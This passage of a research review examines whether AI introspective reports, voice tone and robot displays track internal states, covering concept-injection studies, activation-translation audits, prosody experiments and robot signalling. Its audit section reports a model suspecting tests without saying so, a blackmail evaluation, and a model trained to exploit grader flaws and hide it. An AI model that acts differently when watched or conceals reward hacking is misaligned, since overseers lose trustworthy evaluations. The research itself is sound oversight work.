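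A positive report from Opus 4.1 is therefore good evidence of an injection, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model reports a fifth of these, a trial without a successful report still has a 44% chance of containing an injection. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting an injection of "ocean" but still used the word: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply or the text became garbled.

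The result also depends on telling the model about injections beforehand, which nobody does in ordinary use. When Lindsey skipped that explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had registered the injected concept.

Training also affects the rates. Models that had only learned to continue text often claimed injections that had not happened, and did no better than chance overall. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at successive stages of training. It could tell injected trials from ordinary ones only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When they removed the activation pattern behind refusals from another model, Gemma 3 27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0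 to 7.3%. Chatbots learn to deny having thoughts, which probably hides some of their ability to detect injections.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for bread into the activations before the forced word, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the forced word did not have this effect. The model's answer about what it had meant therefore drew on its earlier activations, although in this case the injected pattern made the answer wrong.

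### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

There is less evidence that a model can identify what has changed in it than that it can detect a change. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4 to 54% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1 to 14%. Llama's ranges were 4 to 32% and 1 to 13%. Neither model claimed to detect an injection in the trials without one, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

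When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The models' wrong guesses were common words for concrete, pleasant things, rather than the near misses (such as "flour" for "bread") that one would expect if the models had partial access to the content.

Lederman and Mahowald think that even the correct answers come from the loophole rather than from recognition. A model that has detected something needs a noun to finish its sentence, and the injection makes "bread" a more likely choice. To test this, they replaced the "Ok" in the model's earlier turn with the concept word. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, correct naming dropped sharply. Macar and colleagues also found that detection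 and naming depend on largely different parts of the network.

Raw detection rates overstate how often these models detect injections. Lindsey had checked that injections do not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original, and at many layers Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so some of the detection is probably real.

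### A change inside the model or an oddity in the prompt

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that models detect injections and ask what that detection consists of. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials, so the results cannot show which one the model is responding to.

The researchers therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but opened the prompt with about twenty lines telling the model that it is obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also often reported injected thoughts in the gaslight trials. When the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

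One of Singh and colleagues' two conditions for introspection in a strong sense is privileged access, which requires a report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain. Concept injection meets this condition by design. Earlier tests that trained models to predict labels researchers had computed from the models' own activations fail it, since Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy with simple classifiers given only the input words.

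The other condition, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a state that represents another state. It resembles Lindsey's fourth criterion. To show why an accurate report may not meet this condition, they imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be accurate, grounded and internal, but the rule would not monitor anything as its own state.

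A model that confuses the two kinds of trial may still have such a state, just as someone can know that a tune is in her head without knowing whether she heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues make a similar concession and conclude only that the evidence is insufficient. But an overseer could not take "I detect an injected thought" as a sign that someone had tampered with these models' activations, since a strange prompt can produce the same report.

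### The reply from inside the network

In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues answered some of these objections in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* by tracing how a model produces its report. They replaced the yes-or-no question with a harder one. The model sees ten numbered words, the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must give that word's number or answer "none". Only the first word fragment of its answer counts, so it has no earlier output to draw on.

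The table gives results for the version with the labels 0 to 9 in order. Random patterns were the same size as the concept patterns but had no meaning.

| Model | Right position, concept injected | "None" when nothing was injected | Right position, random pattern injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 97% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 93% | 0% |

They then looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model reports a position, and in later layers, one or two "router heads" influence which position it names.

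The evidence comes from copying the output of heads from one run into another. When the gate heads' output came from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' output came from a run with an injection at a different word (for example, words 3 and 7), the model named the routers' position in 38 to 40% of trials and the gates' position in 3 to 5%. When the gate heads' output came from a run without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even though the router heads still carried the position.

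A network can therefore contain information about a change without reporting it. Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of this on trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the late layers then suppressed them.

The gate is relevant to Lindsey's fourth criterion because, if the disturbance led straight to a number, a separate gate would have nothing to hold back. Zou and colleagues also argue that introspection and anomaly detection are not mutually exclusive, since detecting an anomaly could be the first stage of introspection. They take the failure with random patterns as evidence against a general alarm, which should respond to any disturbance of that size.

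The random-pattern comparison is weaker than it looks, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for concepts and kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, but did not select the random patterns at all. Lindsey, using a larger size, got Opus 4.1 to respond to random patterns in 9 of 100 trials. Zou and colleagues also did not run the gaslight test. They replaced one of the ten words with the name of a concept, without an injection, and the models seldom picked it out, but one odd word is a much milder manipulation than twenty lines about an obsession. Their study makes a direct reflex unlikely but does not show whether the gate responds to the model's own state or to oddity in general.

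It is also unclear how hard it is to find the position. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B a similar task with nine sentences and trained a probe, a simple, separate classifier that reads the model's activations. The model found the altered sentence in 89.6% of trials and the probe in 99.1%. When the same network had random weights, before any training, the probe was still right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find. A model that can find it may still be unable to report subtler causes, such as picking a television show because it came first on a list.

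### A state that changes choices but not reports

All these experiments use patterns that are irrelevant to the model's task. For oversight, it matters more whether models report states that change what they do. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), Ferrara tested this with a "pain direction" that other researchers had found in open models. This direction is the pattern of activations that separates sentences about pain from matched sentences about fear, sadness and other things. The name does not imply that the model feels anything.

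The pain pattern strongly affects behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83% of trials with this pattern, compared with 16 to 29% with a pattern for sadness.

Ferrara tested whether the models would report the state by injecting it while they carried out neutral tasks, then asking whether anything had changed and what. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, or nothing. Ferrara also asked the same question about the same transcript without the injection, to show how much a model could learn from its own altered words. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Two smaller models, tested at four strengths and with three wordings of the question, named it in at most 4 of 120 trials, and in that case the model named it in 3 from the text alone. Keeping the pattern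 active during the question made little difference at the strength used in the original work on the pain direction. At that strength, no version of the models named pain in more than 1.9% of reports.

The state was still present when the models answered, since a probe at that point could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. After Ferrara trained a small add-on to report the injected state, the models reported it correctly on all 40 tasks held back from training. But such training does not give a model general access to its states. When Ferrara trained the add-on with some states and tested it with others, it named the new ones in 0 to 6% of trials.

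The models' writing, an implicit cue in the terms used for robots, revealed more than their reports, which were explicit signals. Ferrara injected the pattern at high strength and showed the resulting answers to the same kind of model without an injection, which recognised pain in 15 to 79% of them.

This result may not extend to other models, because those tested are fairly small and most belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which may report injections unusually badly. Singh and colleagues found that the larger Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection of any kind. Also, "pain" may be the wrong word for the state. With the pattern injected, Llama wrote words such as "guilty" and "stupid", but never a word for physical pain. That might explain why a model would choose "sadness", but not why it would answer that nothing had changed, which was by far the most common reply. For these models at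 least, a denial is not evidence that the state is absent.

### Having a second model translate the activations

If a model cannot reliably report its own state, another system might read its activations directly. A probe does this, but it can only choose between predefined categories. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that produces free text instead.

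A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations (a list of numbers) from one position in a text, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor estimates the original activations from these paragraphs alone. The error is the squared distance between the original activations *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

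Both models learn from this error. The reconstructor adjusts its output towards the original numbers, while the verbaliser earns a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with what one would get by always guessing the average activations:

variance explained = 1 − (average error of the reconstruction ÷ average error of guessing the mean)

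If guessing the mean leaves an error of 10 and the reconstruction leaves 3, the score is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This procedure does not reward readable English, and in early runs the text sometimes turned into gibberish while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

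### Testing the translations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built translators for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested them in five settings where they could anticipate what the activations should contain. All three translators' descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus translator, for instance, improved from 83% to 86% on a classification task. It reconstructed activations less well than the other two but did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better reconstruction does not always mean more useful descriptions.

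The verbaliser and reconstructor might also have developed a private code, in which word choice or order carried information hidden from human readers. To check, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text must carry most of the information.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour by editing them. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its internal state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house".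 The method thus found a plan before the model wrote it down, and editing the description of the plan could change the line.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when it examined Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the translations referred to Russian long before the reply began, as though the model were treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for a fault in the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

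In another case, the model had to do a sum with a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method of tracing influences inside the network supported this. The translations also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

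The researchers mainly used the method to check whether the model suspected a test without saying so, since a model that suspects one may behave better than it would in real use. They translated the activations at 50 random points in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of the descriptions referred to a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The share of conversations flagged fell or stayed level in all 11 evaluations that the researchers rewrote to look more realistic.

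These percentages do not measure how strongly the model suspected a test. In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it wrote about its suspicions more often than the translations revealed them, probably because 50 points are a small sample of a long reply. Asking the model afterwards would be simpler, but it could then reread the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed, and researchers would have to trust it to answer honestly.

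In another test, automated investigators examined a version of Haiku 3.5 that its developers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Investigators with a translator could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. But the translator had started as a copy of the suspect model, so its output may have reflected knowledge of those flaws in its own weights as well as information in the activations.

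### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The translations contain many false statements. According to one description, a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a royal dynasty, but it did not. Descriptions of the rabbit couplet quoted lines that were not in the prompt.

Training cannot rule this out, because the error is calculated for the whole description, not for each sentence. At a score of 0.7, almost a third of the variance remains unexplained, and a few accurate sentences may account for most of the variance that is explained. A false sentence does not raise the error if it has no effect on the reconstruction, and it can even lower the error. To rebuild the activations for the Korean passage, the reconstructor needs some indication that the subject is Korean court history, and the title of a book that the passage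 never mentions conveys this quite well.

The researchers tested this by deleting claims from the descriptions one at a time. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the passage did more harm than removing unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to determine whether any particular sentence was true. During training, reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

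The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so its descriptions can include inferences that go beyond the activations, worded as confidently as the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for general themes, which are right more often than names and quotations. They also give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring positions in the text.

They derived both rules from claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input. A claim that the model suspects a test, or plans to end a line with "rabbit", can't be checked this way, so they supported their main findings with evidence from outside the translation, such as the effect of editing a description or the faulty training data behind the Russian replies.

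## Speech and what the voice adds to the words

A chatbot that answers aloud adds prosody (the pitch, loudness, speed and pauses of speech) to its words. Most listeners would trust "The last bus leaves at ten" more if it were said quickly than if it were said slowly with a rise at the end. With human speakers this is often sensible, because a person's voice carries information about how sure they are.

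Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, tested 40 people, each alone at a screen. The screen showed a made-up word, such as "bazin", for 16 milliseconds and then masked it. Participants chose between that word and a similar one, such as "bizan", said their choice aloud and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Confidence and correctness affected the sound of the spoken word in different ways. A classifier using only the voice could tell right answers from wrong ones with up to 60% accuracy. This accuracy is modest, but the voice carried some information about correctness that the speakers were not aware of.

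The speakers had no listeners to put on a tone for. In Grice's terms, their hesitation was like the photograph, which is evidence whether or not anyone means to inform. Whether a machine's tone is evidence of this kind depends on how the machine produces it.

### How confidence sounds

*From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) summarises several decades of research on people's voices, including how people speak when they are confident and which voices listeners take to be confident.

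| Feature | How confident people speak | What listeners hear as confident |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster | Faster |
| Loudness | Louder | Louder |
| Pauses | Fewer and shorter | Fewer and shorter |
| Pitch during the utterance | Falling | Falling |
| Average pitch | Lower in some studies, higher in others | Lower |

The last row shows that listeners can rely on a feature that does not reliably indicate confidence even in people. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that unsure speakers take longer to start answering and vary their pitch more. It also warns against measuring doubt by counting each "um", because automatic transcripts may not record fillers reliably and a count misses gradual changes in tone.

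The same cues work in synthetic voices. For *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022) trained a synthesiser on an Irish speaker's unscripted monologues and used it to produce eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version." They made 216 clips by varying each sentence's filler (none, "uh" at the start or "uh" in the middle), speed and pitch. The three speeds averaged from 3.2 to 3.8 syllables per second, and the three pitches from 107 to 147 hertz. The researchers analysed ratings from 34 listeners, who moved a slider between "very hesitant" and "very confident".

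Fillers had the largest effect, and speech sounded less confident with an "uh" in the middle of the sentence than with one at the start. Higher pitch and slower speech also lowered the confidence ratings, and the effects were roughly additive. Pitch mattered more when there was no filler. Some of its effect may have come from a rise at the end of the sentence, because the synthesiser could raise the average pitch that way and the researchers did not control for this.

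In *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* (2024), Bellinghausen, Schröder and colleagues varied pauses, intonation and hesitations in a synthetic voice that answered questions. Both the autistic and the non-autistic listeners, 28 in each group, could hear the different degrees of uncertainty. The autistic listeners rated the answers as somewhat less uncertain, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the ratings for all three cues.

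### Where a machine's tone comes from

Many voice assistants are cascaded pipelines, in which one program transcribes what the user said, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) point out that transcription throws away the user's tone before the system has made any decision.

Converting text to speech also loses information. Suppose the language model is naming a day and gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.51 and "Wednesday" 0.49. The synthesiser receives the word "Tuesday" without the probability, so it reads the word as firmly as if the probability had been 0.99. It sets pitch and timing from the wording, the chosen voice and its training recordings. In Kirkland and colleagues' synthesiser, the experimenters entered the pitch and speed themselves.

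Such a pipeline can still convey doubt if the language model puts it into words. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a text model to use fillers such as "uh" and "I guess" only when they match its confidence. A synthesiser that read out the result would sound unsure in the right places if the model can judge its own confidence.

The other design uses a single model that takes in audio and generates audio, as GPT-Realtime-2 does (OpenAI, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026). The same activations can shape both the words and the tone, so a low probability could in principle make the voice slow down. But the design doesn't guarantee this, and there are several reasons to expect the tone to follow something else.

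A model that learns from recordings of people may imitate their hesitation, for example before a long multiplication, even if it is almost certain to get the answer right. Its tone would then reflect what people find difficult. A cloned voice can also read a sentence in a doubtful tone without having any opinion on whether the sentence is true. *Voice-Cloning Artificial-Intelligence Speakers Can Also Mimic Human-Specific Vocal Expression* (2023) compared 2,700 clips of people and of their cloned voices, looking for the acoustic marks of confident, doubtful and neutral speech.

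Further training can widen the gap. *WavAlign* (2026), a method for training spoken dialogue models, prompts a judge to score the voice "without judging semantic correctness". One criterion is smooth speech, with few stutters, fillers or awkward pauses. This is a reasonable way to make a voice pleasant, but a model that hesitated only when it was likely to be wrong would score lower for hesitating.

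Developers may also add hesitation for style. Becca Caddy, in TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT’s new voice*, counted more than 100 fillers and conversational noises in about 20 minutes. The Maple voice produced 20 "hmmms" in about five minutes, while the Arbor voice made far fewer noises but paused in strange places. The count was informal and covered different conversations, but if changing the voice setting changes how often the system hesitates, much of the hesitation cannot come from doubt about the answer.

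Pauses are also ambiguous because a delay before an answer suggests doubt in people, but a machine's delay may come from a slow connection or a long computation. Fillers can cover the delay, and The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that GPT-Realtime-2 "buys thinking time with stalling tricks". If harder questions take longer to compute, the stalling might partly indicate how hard a question is, but a listener could not tell how much of it was due to network delay.

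There seems to be no published test of whether a speech model's tone tracks the chance that its answer is right. Goupil and Aucouturier's experiment suggests collecting thousands of spoken answers, marking them right or wrong, and checking whether the sound predicts correctness. The test would have to control for wording, since a model might speak more slowly just because it is using rare words. *ProsodyLM* (2025) controls for wording in studying emphasis. It gives a model the same sentence with and without stress on a certain word, then measures how much the stress raises the probability that the model names that word as emphasised.

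### One sentence in two voices

Suppose a voice assistant says "The museum is open on Mondays", and statements it makes with this much support are true 60% of the time. It could say the sentence quickly, in a fairly low voice that falls in pitch at the end. It could also say it more slowly, in a higher voice, with a pause before "Mondays" and a rise in pitch at the end. The transcript and the chance that the museum is open are the same either way.

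A listener who hears the first version might put the chance at 95%, and one who hears the second at 40%. Each can phone the museum, which takes 5 minutes, or risk wasting 60 minutes on a trip. At 95%, the expected waste is 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, so the first listener doesn't phone. But the true chance is 60%, so her expected waste is actually 0.40 × 60 = 24 minutes. The confident tone has led her to lose, on average, 19 minutes more than the call would have taken. The second listener expects to waste 0.60 × 60 = 36 minutes, so she phones, which is the right choice even though her estimate of the chance is too low.

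A voice that always sounded hesitant would not solve the problem, because she would also phone when the assistant was 99% likely to be right and the expected waste was about half a minute. The tone is useful only if it varies with the probability. If half of the assistant's answers are 60% likely to be true and half are 90% likely, and the tone is unrelated to these probabilities, then 75% of the answers are true whether they sound confident or hesitant.

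A developer could add the missing link between a model's confidence estimate and its speech. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its own earlier answer and asks it to pick one of ten phrases for how likely the answer is to be correct, with 0.6 as the border between "better than even" and "likely". A pipeline could put the chosen phrase into the sentence or use it to set the voice. Kirkland and colleagues suggest using fillers for large differences in how uncertain a voice sounds, and pitch and speed for finer ones. Saying the phrase is safer because listeners don't have to work out what the uncertainty refers to, but neither method can be more accurate than the model's estimate.

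### Forecasts read aloud

A listener may hear doubt in a voice without acting on it. Stokes and colleagues tested this by asking people to manage a town's winter road maintenance. On each of 12 nights, participants received a temperature forecast by synthetic speech, in writing or as a chart, and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a fictional budget of $12,000, and a frozen road cost $3,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above a third. Participants earned a small bonus for the money they had left.

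Some forecasts were plain, while others signalled more uncertainty. The uncertain spoken version used hedges such as "might" and "could". The voice paused for 0.2 seconds before each number, and it slowed down and dropped slightly in pitch on numbers and hedges.

In the first experiment, with 109 people, those who heard the forecast took more risks. They switched to salting only when the forecast was 0.4 to 0.5°F colder than the best switching point, while people with charts were within 0.14°F of it. Yet the listeners trusted the forecast most, rating its usefulness, clarity and accuracy 9 to 17% higher than for text and 6 to 14% higher than for charts. The researchers had predicted that charts would be trusted most and speech least. They had also expected plain forecasts to produce better decisions, more confidence and more trust than uncertain ones, but found none of these effects. People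 who read the text were less confident in their decisions than people with charts, although they decided about equally well.

The second experiment had 396 participants. For the 128 who listened, it separated the words from the voice. The table shows how far their switching point was from the best one. A positive number means they salted too readily.

| Words | Voice | Distance from the best switching point |
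|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 0.054°F |
| Plain | Hesitant | 0.029°F |
| Hedged | Plain | −0.011°F |
| Hedged | Hesitant | 0.089°F |
| Hedged | Hesitant, with the melody of a question | 0.113°F |

These differences are tiny and not statistically significant. The five versions also did not differ reliably in how rational the decisions were, how confident people felt or how much they trusted the forecast. Stokes and colleagues had predicted that more signs of uncertainty would improve decisions based on speech, raise confidence and lower trust. Speech led to riskier decisions than text or charts in the first experiment but not in this one, so that finding is uncertain. People still trusted speech more than charts.

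In pilot studies, people ranked the altered voices as less definite, especially the one with a question's melody, so the null result does not mean that listeners couldn't hear the difference in tone. But the changes to the voice were mild, and they lowered the pitch, which usually makes a voice sound more confident. The researchers lowered it because a higher pitch would have sounded like emphasis. Every forecast also stated a most likely temperature and a range with a 50% chance, so the tone could add little.

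The uncertainty in these forecasts was about the weather. Someone who hears a hesitant voice read out "30 degrees" may decide that the reader is unsure of the script, which doesn't help them judge the chance of ice. When a chatbot answers a factual question, the listener wants to know how far to trust the system itself, and the answer usually includes no stated range that they could use instead of the voice.

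### When words and tone disagree

People do act differently when a system expresses doubt about itself, at least in writing. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers used first-person hedges, like the one in the title, participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. The result may differ from that for the road forecasts because these answers were written rather than spoken, or equally because "I'm not sure" is plainly about the speaker and came without a numerical range.

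A system can hesitate in speech without seeming less competent. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people played an online game in which they and a speech agent took turns describing objects for the other to find. For some players, the agent began its descriptions with "uh" or "um". Among 56 players who rated the agent before and after the game, ratings of the fluent agent's competence and dependability fell significantly, while those of the hesitant agent hardly changed. Perhaps the players took the hesitation as a sign of care, or the fluent voice raised expectations that the game did not meet. The researchers had recorded the hesitations in advance, so they did not reflect the agent's internal state.

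Tone seems to affect how confident a speaker sounds even when the words express doubt. All of the sentences in Kirkland and colleagues' study began with the hedge "I think", yet listeners rated the fast, low-pitched versions without fillers as the most confident. They rated how confident the speaker sounded, but not whether they believed the sentence. Only Stokes and colleagues' second experiment both put words and tone in conflict and measured decisions, and neither affected the decisions.

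AI systems that process speech rely mostly on the words rather than the voice. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested how well six audio models recognised the emotion in a voice. The models were right 78 to 100% of the time when the words matched the tone, and 29 to 52% of the time when they conflicted with it. One model, DeSTA2.5, identified the speaker correctly in 99% of cases when the voice was the only clue, but in 35% when the words suggested someone else.

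Bartelds and colleagues found the same pattern in four commercial voice systems that work directly from audio, including GPT-Realtime-2. The systems ended calls with crying callers who said that nothing was wrong, and approved bank transfers that callers authorised in frightened voices. Yet three of the four could reliably identify the distress, fear or sarcasm when asked about it directly. Telling the systems to pay attention to the voice helped only partly and inconsistently. Developers who use a model to check whether an assistant's tone fits its words would therefore have to ask that model explicitly about the tone, and the words might still sway its answer.

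## Generated pictures, displays and lights

How far people can rely on a machine's picture depends on how the picture is connected to the machine's internal state. Software can compute a display from the machine's plan, as when a delivery robot projects its stored path. A robot can also generate an image of its goal and use that image to choose its movements. When a model draws a picture of itself on request, the picture may have no connection to anything that drives its behaviour.

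### Showing the plan where it will happen

Software projects a robot's path by taking the planned positions from the robot's map, working out where they lie on the floor in front of the projector, and lighting them up. See-through glasses can show the path to one person by tracking the wearer's head and drawing it so that it seems to lie on the real floor. Both pictures match the plan because they are drawn from it, but they can appear in the wrong place if the robot's map is misaligned with the room.

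Everyone nearby can see a projection without special equipment. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which an arrow on the floor successfully showed people which way a robot would pass them in a hallway. *ReachVox* (2025) mentions a comparison in which 20 people found a projected work zone more plausible than one shown in a headset. But objects block the light, bright surroundings wash it out, and a flat projection cannot easily show an arm moving through the air.

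Rosen, Whitney and colleagues tested a headset on that harder problem in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017). Thirty-two people judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks stacked on a table. Each judged the same 14 movements in three ways. With the headset, they saw the arm's future positions as blue shapes over the real table. With a monitor, they saw the same shapes in a computer model of the scene, which they could turn with a mouse. With neither, they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

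| What people saw | Correct judgements | Mean time to decide | Agreement that it helped them predict collisions (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in the headset | 76% | 11.95 seconds | 5.28 |
| Plan on the monitor | 66% | 19.39 seconds | 3.38 |
| The moving arm only | 60% | Not comparable | 4.06 |

People judged significantly more accurately with the headset than with the monitor. The monitor did not significantly improve accuracy over having no picture. Headset wearers also decided 7.4 seconds (38%) sooner. (The paper reports 62% because it divides the difference by the shorter time.) People rated the monitor as less helpful than watching the arm with no picture, although they judged at least as well with the monitor.

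Part of the headset's advantage may have come from a better view of the blocks, because its wearers saw the real table while the monitor showed a cloud of points from a depth camera. Everyone started with the trials that had no picture, so practice may have raised the later scores. This does not affect the comparison between headset and monitor, because the researchers alternated which of the two came first.

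A more recent experiment, *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026), gave both groups the same information and more to do. Thirty people walked through a cluttered room to stations that a four-legged robot had found, as if searching a collapsed building. Half used a phone with a map, and half wore glasses that drew the routes on the floor and added a small map. Both displays showed the robot's position and the next 4.5 metres of its path. Three times during the task, the researchers blanked the view and asked participants six questions about the robot and the surroundings.

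At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. But the glasses did not help people work out what the robot's movement meant, predict where it would go next, or notice a remote-control car, a low obstacle or a passer-by. The graphics drawn over the room may have taken up their attention. Eye tracking showed that people with glasses looked at the map much less than the others looked at their phones, but looked at the graphics instead. They also felt less distracted by the display than people with phones did, but their answers about the room did not show that they were.

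The two results are compatible. Rosen and colleagues' participants had only one question to answer, and the overlay showed the whole movement they needed to judge. In the later study, people had to walk and watch for hazards, and the arrows may have stopped short of the part of the room they were asked about. With 15 people in each group, Qu and colleagues could also have missed a moderate benefit. A researcher steered their robot along a fixed route, so the experiment does not show what happens when a robot changes its plan after people have acted on the old arrows.

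### Why people have to learn a light code

An indicator light carries much less information than a drawn path. *The Power of Color* (2018) points out that a designer can vary the light's colour, brightness and timing. But a blinking yellow strip does not look like a left turn the way an arrow does, so the designer has to assign a state to each pattern, and people have to know which state each pattern stands for.

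People already know some of these codes. In Schreiter and colleagues' experiments, which showed different signals on the same robot's light strip, people correctly identified a pulsing red light as an error in 77% of responses, but a pulsing white light as a request for attention in only 39%. The researchers attribute the result for red to its long use in traffic signals and household devices. But the robot pulsed red both when it had a fault and when something blocked its way, so someone who correctly read the light as an error could not tell whether the robot needed repair or a clear path.

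An unfamiliar signal can be almost useless until people see it used. Hart, Yedidsion and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence*, sent a robot and a person towards each other along a test corridor less than two metres wide. The robot signalled with a light and then moved to its left, into the path of anyone who kept to the right, as people in North America usually do. It came into conflict with 90% of participants who had not seen the signal before, but only 20% of those who had first seen the robot use it while turning at the far end of the corridor, before it mattered to them.

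Nobody told these people what the light meant, but most of them understood it after a single example. A robot in a public building can't always provide that example, because it would have to recognise that a person was new to it and find a reason to turn while she was watching but still far away.

In the 2019 experiment, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues gave no demonstration. All 11 people who saw the light came into conflict with the robot, as people had in pilot trials without a signal. When the robot instead showed an animated head that turned towards its intended lane, 8 of 16 people came into conflict with it. People probably understood the head better because they watch each other's heads in corridors. When team members walked through a busy university building while looking the wrong way, they came into conflict with 49% of oncoming pedestrians, compared with 30% when they looked where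 they were going. The robot did not see with its drawn eyes, so the turning head was an explicit signal that imitated an implicit human cue.

### Pictures that steer a robot

Some robots generate a picture of the result they are to achieve before they move. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-VLA*, describe a model that works this way. Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in the sink". The model receives a camera image of the kitchen and generates a second image of how the scene should look a little later, perhaps with the gripper closed around the cup. It then generates a short series of movements to get there. The robot carries them out, takes a new photograph and starts again. In symbols, with *s* for images, *a* for movements and *l* for the instruction:

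goal image: *ŝ*ₜ₊ₙ ~ P(*s*ₜ₊ₙ | *s*ₜ, *l*)

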